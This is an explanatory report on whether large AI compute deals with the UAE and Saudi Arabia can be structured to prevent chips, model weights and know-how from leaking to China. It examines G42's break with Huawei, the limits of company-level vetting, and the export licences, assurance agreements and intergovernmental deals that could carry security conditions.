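# Can large AI compute deals with authoritarian-aligned states be structured to prevent technology transfer?

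## What a large compute deal is and how its technology can leak

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute deal is an agreement to supply or operate such chips on a large scale in another country. Since 2024, American companies have made several of these deals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two monarchies with ample money and energy. Both also do a lot of business with China, to which the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips.

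"Authoritarian-aligned" is a loose label for a host state that is authoritarian itself or keeps close ties with an authoritarian rival of the supplier. It is not a legal category but describes the risk that American technology reaches someone the deal does not authorise, above all Chinese companies and state bodies. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* quotes a May 2025 post in which David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that this problem was "easily addressed with a security agreement and a 'trust but verify' approach". Days later, eight Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, wrote to the administration to ask for guardrails against onward export to Russia and China. Both sides accepted that a deal needs safeguards but disagreed about how hard it is to make them work.

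### The Gulf deals so far

The UAE has the longest record, and most of it runs through G42, an AI and data-centre company in Abu Dhabi.

- April 2024: Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, for a minority stake and a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, a binding contract in which companies promise governments security measures.
- May 2025: The US and UAE governments announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. Only American "hyperscalers" (the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power.
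- November 2025: The US government approved sales to two Gulf companies directly, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the amount as the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is 35,000 for each company, as Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, makes clear.
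- July 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, let certain recipients in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without an export licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies.

Construction has lagged behind the announcements. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed a first delivery of Nvidia chips in May 2026, and the UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts (MW) of campus capacity within the year in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two buildings that will supply the first 200 MW are finished and commissioning is starting.

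### What is sold, and who does what

The smallest unit of sale is a chip, but for large sites Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks, cabinets that it says each hold 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. One rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to *GB300 NVL72*, a description of the design by the server maker RDP. A buyer of racks therefore also needs a building with a large power supply and extensive plumbing. The last layer is the cloud service, in which a customer runs programs over a network, or queries a model that someone else has installed, without touching a chip. First Abu Dhabi Bank, which agreed in 2024 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, is one such customer.

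The risk of leakage depends heavily on whether the customer buys hardware or a cloud service. A company that buys racks could ship them abroad, whereas a cloud provider can close a customer's account.

A large compute deal involves five parties. The chip supplier, usually Nvidia, sells the hardware. The owner pays for the data centre and holds title to it. The operator runs it and controls the administrator accounts, which are used to set who can use each machine and read the data on it. Tenants rent the computing power. The host state is the country where the data centre is located, and its police and courts have authority over the people inside.

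One company can hold several of these roles, and deals that look alike from outside can distribute them quite differently. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four Gulf deals. It describes two Saudi projects dating from May 2025 that have Humain as the local partner. Amazon Web Services will run the cloud with its own servers at one, an "AI Zone", while Humain itself operates the other, a set of Nvidia-equipped "AI factories". A Humain manager who wanted to let in an unauthorised customer would need to get past Amazon at the AI Zone, but would not need to get past anyone outside Humain at the AI factories.

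The operator's job can also be split. At Stargate UAE, the first cluster planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, Chavez expects G42 to own and run the physical facility while OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms run the AI systems inside it. G42 would then control physical access to the machines, while the American firms would control logins. A tenant can also rent out computing capacity to its own customers. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius is the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, in north-western Saudi Arabia. Nebius is itself a cloud company, so the machines' end users may be its customers.

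The owner and the host state can be hard to tell apart. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. A promise by either company to keep something from its own government would offer little protection.

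### A cluster of 35,000 chips

One example from the November 2025 approvals is a single cluster of 35,000 GB300 chips. At 72 chips per rack, the cluster would fill about 486 racks weighing about 660 tonnes in total.

The cluster's power needs are less certain. A GB300 can draw 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so the chips alone could draw 49 MW. Counting whole racks at 120 kilowatts each gives 58 MW, excluding storage, cooling plant and networking outside the racks. The Middle East Institute's ratio of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt would put the cluster at 70 MW. Humain's latest expansion plan has 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio the cluster would need about 109 MW, though part of Humain's order is for a newer generation of chip. An estimate of 100 MW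 is therefore towards the high end but reasonable for a complete site. It is half of what the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi can supply, and 2% of the planned campus's capacity.

The 35,000 chips in the example are far fewer than the governments have discussed. According to press reports summarised by Chavez, a preliminary agreement might let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of these, about three times the number in the example, and American firms operating in the UAE would get the rest.

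An inspector who had only a deal's headline number, whether in gigawatts or chip equivalents, would not know how many chips to look for. Chavez gives about 100,000 GB300s for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, or 10 kilowatts per chip. That is several times what the hardware needs, so the site presumably has room for many more chips later. The approvals cover the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and the physical count could differ if a buyer chose another model. Microsoft reports its 2025 licences for the UAE as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, a much older Nvidia chip, although it is shipping GB300s.

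### Four ways out

The most familiar way for technology to leak is for someone to move the chips. This is the simplest form of diversion, a term that also covers giving use of the chips to someone the deal does not authorise. AI hardware is hard to steal from a running data centre because of its size, which supports Sacks's argument that it is unlike "diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Stealing 1% of the example cluster would mean removing 350 chips, about five racks and nearly seven tonnes of liquid-cooled equipment, and the operator would see the machines go offline. Size is much less of an obstacle if a shipment goes to the wrong address before installation, or if the buyer was a front from the start, because freight companies can easily move seven tonnes.

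Through remote access, a tenant in another country can rent time on the chips and send its work over the network while the hardware stays in its rack. Foreign customers are much of the business case for these deals. The Commerce Department advertised the Abu Dhabi campus as a platform for the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km. Humain already has a cluster of AMD chips serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The safeguard is therefore customer checks, which verify who a tenant is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing power for.

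Renting a chip provides as much computing as smuggling one. A tenant that rents 350 chips around the clock for a year gets about 3 million chip-hours, the same as a smuggler would get from 350 working chips over that year. But the operator can cut the tenant off in minutes, while smuggled chips keep working until they wear out.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Any data center that runs a model holds its weights. Microsoft already uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so this exposure exists today. It hardly matters for models whose developers publish the weights. Weights are also unusually small. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a copy would fit on a portable drive. A single GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, so the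 model would fill a twentieth of one rack out of 486. Limiting the number of chips in a deal therefore does almost nothing to reduce this risk. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

Know-how is the vaguest of the channels, and it is much harder to measure what a person has learned than to count racks of chips. It covers how to build and cool a large cluster, how to keep thousands of chips working on one job, and how to train a model well, and it passes through staff, contractors and partner firms. Much of this transfer is deliberate. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers, along with a new engineering centre and a research laboratory in Abu Dhabi. It has promised to train a million people in the country by the end of 2027. Most of that training is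 in ordinary digital skills, which are of no use for building a frontier model. But the knowledge of a handful of engineers who have run a 35,000-chip training job would be useful, and they can change employers. American law covers some of this transfer through its rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States.

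These channels are partly substitutes, so it is risky to judge a deal by its strongest safeguard. A Chinese AI company that cannot obtain the chips themselves may rent access to them, and one that can do neither may seek a copy of the finished model.

### Leaks to the host and leaks through it

Host states are paying for some transfer of technology. The UAE and Saudi Arabia want domestic AI industries, and Saudi officials have described the Nvidia-equipped cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models. If "technology transfer" meant any gain in the host's own capability, every one of these deals would fail to prevent it.

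Since July 2026, American rules have treated the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, as approved recipients of advanced AI chips. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence, even for its offices in the UAE, according to Mondaq's account of guidance that BIS issued in May 2026. The licence requirement for such companies therefore depends on their nationality rather than the location of their offices. Who counts as an authorised user can also change while the chips stay where they are. Giving the Emirati armed forces computing power without a licence naming them would have been diversion in 2025, but it is lawful now.

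A host that is legally authorised to receive the technology can still pass it on, either as a matter of policy or through an official or engineer acting privately. The host can also change its alignment over the life of a data centre, and it would keep whatever it had learned by then. Whether a deal can prevent transfer therefore needs separate answers for the host and for third parties, even though third parties may well get the technology through the host.

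### What counts as prevention

"Prevent" covers measures of very different strength, and announcements of "strong security guarantees" do not say which kind they contain.

A measure can block a channel completely. If nobody loads a laboratory's newest weights onto machines in Abu Dhabi, nobody can copy them there. Such blocks are rare, and they tend to deny the host something it wanted.

More often, a measure limits how much can be lost. For example, the supplier could ship the 35,000 chips in batches of 5,000 and hold each batch until inspectors have counted the previous one. The buyer could still divert chips, but not much more than one batch, about 70 racks, before deliveries stopped.

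Other measures only help detect a loss. G42 is piloting a monitoring system that, according to the UAE Embassy, will show American partners in real time whether anyone unauthorised is using its clusters. As described, the system still depends on someone acting on what it shows. Sacks's "trust but verify" also relies mostly on detection.

The value of detection depends on the channel. If an operator discovers after a week that a tenant with 350 chips is a front for a Chinese company, it can close the account and limit the loss to about 59,000 chip-hours. Discovering that five racks are missing doesn't bring them back, but the supplier can withhold the next shipment. Once model weights have been copied out, even an alarm a minute later is too late to prevent the loss. Detection can still deter an attempt, but only if the other side expects to be caught and has something to lose.

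A security measure's effectiveness also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Guards employed by G42 may protect well against an outside thief, but they cannot protect against a decision by the UAE government, whose national security adviser oversees the company.

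## Vetting the partner and cutting its ties to the rival state

Vetting G42 turned into a negotiation. American officials named the Chinese ties that worried them, and G42 cut those ties, or said it had, to get access to chips. How much this lowers the risk of leakage depends on which ties actually ended and on who else in Abu Dhabi kept ties to China.

### What a vetter examines

- Ultimate owners: The vetter follows the shares up to the people or state bodies that can give the company orders, then looks at what else they control.
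- Executives: Earlier employers, business partners and changes of citizenship all count.
- Installed equipment: Chinese servers and network switches need updates and repairs, which give their maker a regular reason to send software or staff into the data centre.
- Investments: A stake in a Chinese technology company gives the partner an interest in that company's success, and sometimes a seat on its board.
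- Sister companies: A firm with the same owner can keep up a relationship that the partner has dropped.
- Military links: These cover the partner's own sales to defence buyers and the host state's dealings with the rival's armed forces.

A vetter can check equipment by walking through the building with an inventory, but most of the other evidence is either paperwork from the partner's own group or intelligence that outsiders cannot test. Public information about G42 falls into four grades. An item is witnessed if people with access say they saw it, documented if a company or government has itself put it on record, alleged if it rests on press reports or an opponent's account, and denied if G42 disputes it. Some items are both alleged and denied.

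### What worried American officials in 2023

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies were investigating G42. According to The Decoder, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had raised G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies with his Emirati counterpart, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. American officials feared that G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Tahnoon, a brother of the UAE's president, is also G42's chairman and controlling shareholder, as Gordon notes in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023).

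The CIA had written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He went to college in the United States and worked as chief technology officer of the software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter, according to The Wire China. He and G42 also helped create ToTok, a messaging app that the UAE government used to spy on its users. According to the Washington Institute, he made a deal between Pegasus and Huawei shortly before G42's founding. Xiao has confirmed that he gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. Much of this history concerns surveillance for the UAE, so it is better evidence of how closely G42's management has worked with the Emirati state than of Xiao's relations with China.

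In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on its Entity List, which would have required exporters to get a licence before selling to it. He said G42 had worked with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024). G42 "categorically denied" having ties to the Chinese government. In a statement quoted in EnterpriseAM's *G42 caught in crossfire of US-China trade war*, it said partnerships with some Chinese companies were normal for a global technology firm.

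G42 also said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. But by its own account, it owned shares in Chinese technology companies until November 2023, and that same month one of its executives said it was still replacing Chinese hardware. The strategy may have existed in 2022, but G42 broke with Chinese companies later, under pressure.

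### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the CIA had also sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades in the agency, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 under cover as a diplomat to assess G42. He examined the company's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post.

*无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), adds from the same story that the CIA intercepted communications and gathered information from other G42 employees, while G42 invited the Americans to check its staff and databases. American intelligence could not confirm any dealings between G42 and China beyond ordinary business.

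No commercial supplier could carry out such an intrusive check, and if it found nothing, that deserves some weight. But 环球时报 was arguing that Washington uses national security as a pretext for unfair competition, so it had a motive to stress that the spies found nothing. The Jerusalem Post says only that the operation helped to ease suspicions.

Over time, Gannon also became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what Washington wanted G42 to change before it would release sensitive technology. This probably sped up the changes, but someone who coaches a company through its assessment is no longer a detached judge of it. Gannon has since left the CIA and helps connect American companies with Emirati officials, NDTV reports. These accounts contain no indication that the prospect of such work affected his assessment. Still, a supplier that commissions its own vetting would do well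 to agree in advance that the assessor won't take such work later.

### The Huawei equipment

Huawei had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023).

The best evidence that G42 followed through comes from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024, and a G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, including Huawei's. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed. According to 环球时报, Cisco equipment replaced it.

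The removal of Chinese equipment is the best-supported part of G42's break with China, though the evidence is second-hand. The CSIS researchers did not see the removal, and Microsoft, as an investor in G42, had an interest in its success. Microsoft's staff could vouch only for the rooms they entered. G42 would need a complete inventory of every site, checked by someone without a stake in the company, to show that no Chinese equipment remains.

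The dollar figure probably overstates what G42 gave up, because one of its representatives admitted that a large part of the equipment had already lost much of its value. If half the value had gone, for example, G42 would still have given up $850 million to $1 billion for a gesture, a large sum compared with the $1.5 billion that Microsoft invested.

CSIS suggests that China and the UAE may have had a quiet understanding, because China did not complain publicly, although it has done so when other countries removed Chinese equipment. That silence seems like weak evidence. An Emirati foreign ministry official told CSIS that China was putting heavy pressure on the UAE in private, and Huawei was the top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024, neither of which suggests that Chinese suppliers had willingly agreed to leave.

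Removing Huawei's machines ends the company's maintenance access but does not prevent remote access to the American chips that replace them. Washington also wanted Huawei out for other reasons. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei, as Lim reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (2024). Official support for the removal was therefore partly about who builds the region's digital infrastructure, and a vetter should not treat all of it as a judgement that G42 was secure.

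### The Chinese shareholdings

G42 told CSIS that in November 2023 it had sold its passive investments in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and in two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. In February 2024 its $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the Financial Times that it had divested from all its investments in China. Xiao later told Bloomberg that G42 therefore no longer needed any physical presence in China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. Gallagher welcomed the sale.

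Five months after the fund's statement, Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. G42 could truthfully say that it no longer owned the shares, but Tahnoon oversees both companies. CSIS calls this "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

Gallagher argued that any investment in China helps fund its military build-up and surveillance, and on that view moving the shares to Lunate changed nothing. For a compute deal, the narrower worry is that technology will leak. The shares were never an important channel for that, because a passive stake in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The transfer is more useful as evidence about G42's candour, since the company presented the sale as proof of its separation from China but left journalists to find out who the buyer was.

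CSIS also notes that Lunate advertises a fund that tracks Chinese and Hong Kong shares, with 27.7% of it in Alibaba and 18.9% in Meituan. This is very weak evidence of ties to China, since any investor can hold such an index fund without dealing with the companies in it.

### Companies that made no break

G42 is not the only Emirati company that works with American technology firms. The state-owned telecoms company e&, formerly Etisalat, launched a 5G computing platform with Huawei in March 2022, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, while G42 was publicising its exit from China, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, under which the two would keep working together across e&'s infrastructure, including data centres. That October, e& announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon Web Services. CSIS found it unclear whether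 Huawei's work could affect American-run data centres in the UAE.

The two groups have also jointly owned Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. As of 2021, G42 held 60% and e& held 40%, but a vetter would need the current share register before drawing conclusions from those figures. Part-ownership can give a shareholder board papers, building plans and a say in the choice of contractors, though it does not automatically give access to the machine rooms. If e& still had those rights, a check of G42 alone would miss a Khazna shareholder with a current Huawei partnership.

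### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation is that China used technology from G42 to upgrade long-range air-to-air missiles. Sevastopulo (2025), in *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed*, reported this for the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with intelligence that US agencies had obtained in 2022. Two of them said the technology had gone to Huawei. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, and it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use it. The UAE may not have broken any law.

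Six sources make it likely that the intelligence existed, but they do not show that it was correct. Some retellings also add details. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the transfer included "components". *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats mainly about an Emirati stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company, describes what was transferred as "U.S. technology". Middle East Eye's summary mentions neither components nor an American origin. If the software was American, G42 passed on a supplier's technology, which is what a compute deal is meant to prevent. If it was G42's own, G42 betrayed no one's trust, but the episode is still a warning about the partner because it shows that G42 was willing to sell sensitive software to Huawei.

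The allegation and the CIA's reported failure to find anything beyond ordinary business could both be true. Huawei is a large customer with many civilian products, so selling it flight software might well have looked like ordinary business to G42. Xiao himself said in November 2023 that G42 could keep data safe while it held the data, but lost that kind of control once data or models reached its clients. A vetter who looks for secret links to the Chinese military could miss an open sale to a company with such links.

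G42 denied ties to China's "military industrial complex" in January 2024, almost two years before the missile story appeared, so its denial was general and did not address this specific claim. If the transfer happened, no later divestment could undo it, because Huawei would still have the software.

### What American officials now say

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42's earlier ties to China were severed. He added that the US government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps", according to a report by the Gulf business news site AGBI, reproduced in MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026).

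Helberg also told the committee that when Washington raises concerns about "various transactions involving China", the UAE works to address them (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). He said Washington has similar concerns about most American partners, including Canada. His account makes the UAE sound cooperative, but it also implies that troubling transactions keep coming up and that the safeguard depends on Washington noticing them.

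By April 2026 the State Department was tying continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government reports in *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department had shifted some of its emphasis from G42's past to checks on its current conduct.

| Item | Grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removed Huawei equipment | Witnessed by Microsoft staff; the dollar value is G42's own | An independent inventory of every site |
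| G42 gave up its Chinese shares | Documented in G42's own statements | Sale contracts that name buyers and prices |
| Lunate received the shares | Alleged, in a Bloomberg report | Lunate's list of holdings and its ownership records |
| e& works with Huawei | Documented in public announcements | The contracts and the sites they cover |
| e& owns 40% of Khazna | Documented for 2021 only | The current share register |
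| The CIA found only ordinary business | Alleged, in press accounts | The assessment itself, which is secret |
| G42 has ties to the Chinese state or military | Alleged by Gallagher, denied by G42 | Contracts and payment records |
| G42's technology improved Chinese missiles | Alleged; only a general, earlier denial | The 2022 intelligence and G42's contracts with Huawei |
| G42's ties to China are over | Documented as an official's qualified opinion | The due diligence behind Helberg's statement |

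Apart from the equipment removal, nothing on the list has a witness from outside the Emirati companies who has described what they saw.

### Humain's shorter history

Humain is harder to assess than G42 because its first big American deals date only from May 2025 and its commitments on Chinese equipment are much less visible. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals for both companies conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That wording does not by itself commit Humain to anything about Huawei, and Pietsch notes that BIS was still discussing the requirements with both companies when it announced the approvals.

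A pledge by Humain to avoid Chinese equipment would also need a different test. Microsoft's staff could watch Huawei machines leave a building, but if Humain kept its pledge, there would be no removal to observe. Inspectors would have to compare Humain's purchase records with the equipment in its racks, and repeat the check after every expansion.

Chinese equipment at neighbouring sites and sister companies is at least as large a problem in Saudi Arabia as in Abu Dhabi. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks across the Gulf, and much of that infrastructure is still running, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The article describes Chinese leverage as particularly strong at Neom, the Saudi new-city project where Humain plans its large campus. If the campus shared networks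 with the rest of Neom, an inventory of Humain's own racks would miss any Chinese equipment on those networks.

A former senior American official who doubted the UAE's loyalty to the United States told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better." This is one anonymous opinion, and Humain has not yet had to give up anything comparable to G42's Huawei equipment.

### Why a company's break does not bind the state

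G42's break is decent evidence that it will give up Chinese partners as long as American chips are worth more to it. The company accepted a real loss, did at least part of what Washington asked, and shut one supplier out of its data centres.

The Emirati government has never offered to do the same for the whole country. One top official told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, in an "isolated part of our economy". Another called a complete break with China "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. The two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, three months after Microsoft announced its investment in G42. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose. Intelligence leaked in 2023 suggested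 that construction was still going on.

Tahnoon's several roles make this worse, because he could keep every promise G42 has made and still let another company he oversees work with Huawei, as seems to have happened with the shares. A supplier could ask for promises that cover every company he controls, but it would then be asking the UAE's national security adviser to limit the state's own dealings with China, which goes well beyond what Emirati officials say they will accept.

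The break may also last only as long as the American lead in technology, which Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS was their main reason for choosing the American side. If that lead shrank, the UAE could turn back to Chinese suppliers, as it did for 5G. A senior Microsoft executive argued that switching back would soon become too difficult, because so much would depend on Microsoft's systems. CSIS is sceptical, since large AI companies can afford the engineers to move between platforms. G42 is already trying to make its services run on several kinds of chip.

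American policy has encouraged individual companies, rather than the UAE as a whole, to cut ties with China. One Emirati official complained in 2024 that the export rules were clear for individual companies but not for the country, and said this made the government hesitant to go further. In July 2026, Commerce moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries, citing its status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Commerce did not cite a wider break with Chinese technology. e&, Lunate and the air force remained free to deal with China, and G42 cannot make commitments on their behalf.

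## Choosing the legal instrument that carries the conditions

A promise to keep Huawei equipment out of a data centre, or to turn away Chinese tenants, needs a legal instrument to make it binding. The instrument determines who must obey, who may check compliance and what the penalties are for a breach. Five kinds are available for a Gulf deal, and one deal can use several. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, came under both export licences and an assurance agreement.

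| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can require | Who may inspect | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual export licence | The exporter, and buyers that accept its conditions | Whatever BIS writes into it, for a stated quantity and stated recipients | BIS, and anyone else the conditions name | Fines, prison, loss of access to American goods | Expiry, revocation, or a rule that removes the need for a licence |
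| Advance approval of a data centre | The approved company, and exporters that rely on the approval | Customer details, security measures, reports, assurances from the host state | US officials, on site | As for a licence, plus loss of the approval | Withdrawal by the US government |
| Company assurance agreement | The companies that sign | Whatever they negotiate | Whoever the contract names | Money, through a court or arbitrator | The contract's own terms |
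| Agreement between governments | The two states | Laws, policing, limits on the host state's own conduct | Officials, as far as the host consents | Trade or diplomatic retaliation | A decision by either government |
| List of approved recipients | Mainly exporters, who must check the list | In the UAE's case, only that the right parties receive and use the chips | BIS, under its general powers | Removal from the list; fines for shipping outside it | An expiry date or a new rule |

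### Licences and advance approvals

An export licence permits a particular sale, so BIS can fit the conditions to the buyer by capping the quantity, naming the recipients and requiring reports on tenants. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the terms and certifications in an application become part of the export regulations. A buyer that signs a false statement therefore breaks American law as well as its promise to the supplier.

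The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine for violations of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A shipment of servers worth $100 million could therefore bring a fine of $200 million. Wilful violations can also bring prison sentences of up to 20 years. But these penalties work best at deterring people and companies within reach of American courts, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Against a company in Abu Dhabi, BIS's practical recourse is to cut off further American goods.

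Licensing is also slow when a deal involves tens of thousands of chips and many separate shipments. BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024 partly to reduce this delay. According to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the aim was "quick and reliable" export to data centres that the agency had already approved. BIS examines the site once, and exporters can then ship to it without a new application each time.

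The examination can go further than a normal licence review. BIS may ask for detailed information about the operator's customers and security, and the host government must give assurances that the technology will be safe, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS modelled the programme on an older one, which also requires approved companies to admit American officials for on-site reviews.

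None of the main Gulf deals relies on this programme, although it looks on paper like the best fit for a large compute deal. It attaches the conditions to the site where the chips will operate, and it involves both the operator and the host state. The Biden administration revised the programme in January 2025 through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with caps on chips for many countries. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

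It then dropped the idea of a general replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress so on July 14, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The terms for the Gulf therefore come from separate bargains with each country, and suppliers have no common standard for judging them.

### The public terms of the Microsoft–G42 agreement

Microsoft and G42 have not published their assurance agreement of April 2024. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Microsoft executives, including the company's president, Brad Smith, who described some of its terms to Reuters the following month:

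- G42 has to check who its customers are, and it may not let Chinese companies use Microsoft's technology to train models.
- G42 has to comply with American export rules as they change.
- Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London.
- Each company gives security assurances to its own government. At that point the two governments had no agreement with each other that covered the transfers.

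A month after the companies announced a binding agreement, Smith said that many details were still open, including how to protect model weights, which Microsoft might send to the UAE in a second phase. Weights are the easiest asset to copy. One idea for protecting them was a "vault within a vault", a part of the data centre with its own physical barriers.

The clause requiring arbitration in London is the most useful of the known terms. Because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, a supplier would have good reason to avoid a lawsuit in an Emirati court. Arbitration abroad avoids that, and Microsoft said it could pursue G42's assets in many countries. The size of the penalties is not public, though, and they may be too small to deter G42's very rich owners. An arbitrator can also only award money after a breach, which would do little to make up for the loss of model weights.

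A bigger problem is that Microsoft decides whether to enforce the contract. If it found a Chinese company among G42's tenants, it would have to choose between resolving the matter quietly and starting a public dispute with a company it partly owns. The known terms don't give the US government the right to bring a claim itself.

Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that the executive branch had not comprehensively briefed Congress on the agreement and that he was worried about the guardrails against Chinese espionage. In July 2024, he and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the deal went further.

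Their complaint points to a real difference between the instruments. BIS keeps licences confidential too, but under the 2018 act the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can get the information on request. That right covers what companies submit for export control, not every contract between two private companies.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the agreement secret, since describing the security measures would help someone trying to get around them. But Microsoft could publish the size of the penalties, the frequency of inspections and the categories of forbidden user without making its data centres any less secure.

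The contract has one advantage over a licence, which is that it binds G42 for as long as the companies agreed, even if American export rules change.

### The agreement between governments

G42 cannot make promises on behalf of the Emirati state, but the state can make them itself in an agreement with Washington. That agreement can require measures no company can deliver, such as criminal penalties for diversion, customs checks and entry for foreign inspectors.

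The US and UAE governments made such an agreement in May 2025. The White House summary said that the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including strong protections against diversion. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would get at home.

BIS thinks the UAE is keeping its commitments. In the Federal Register, it calls the country "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods and says a BIS export control officer stationed there works with the Emirati authorities. But the officer depends on the cooperation of the government whose companies hold the chips.

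Enforcement is the main weakness, because neither side can take the other to court in the ordinary way. The United States could withhold chips or downgrade the UAE's trade status, but either step would harm its relationship with a major defence partner. BIS cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran as one reason for the favourable rule of July 2026. An official who discovered that five racks had gone missing would have to weigh the loss against that relationship.

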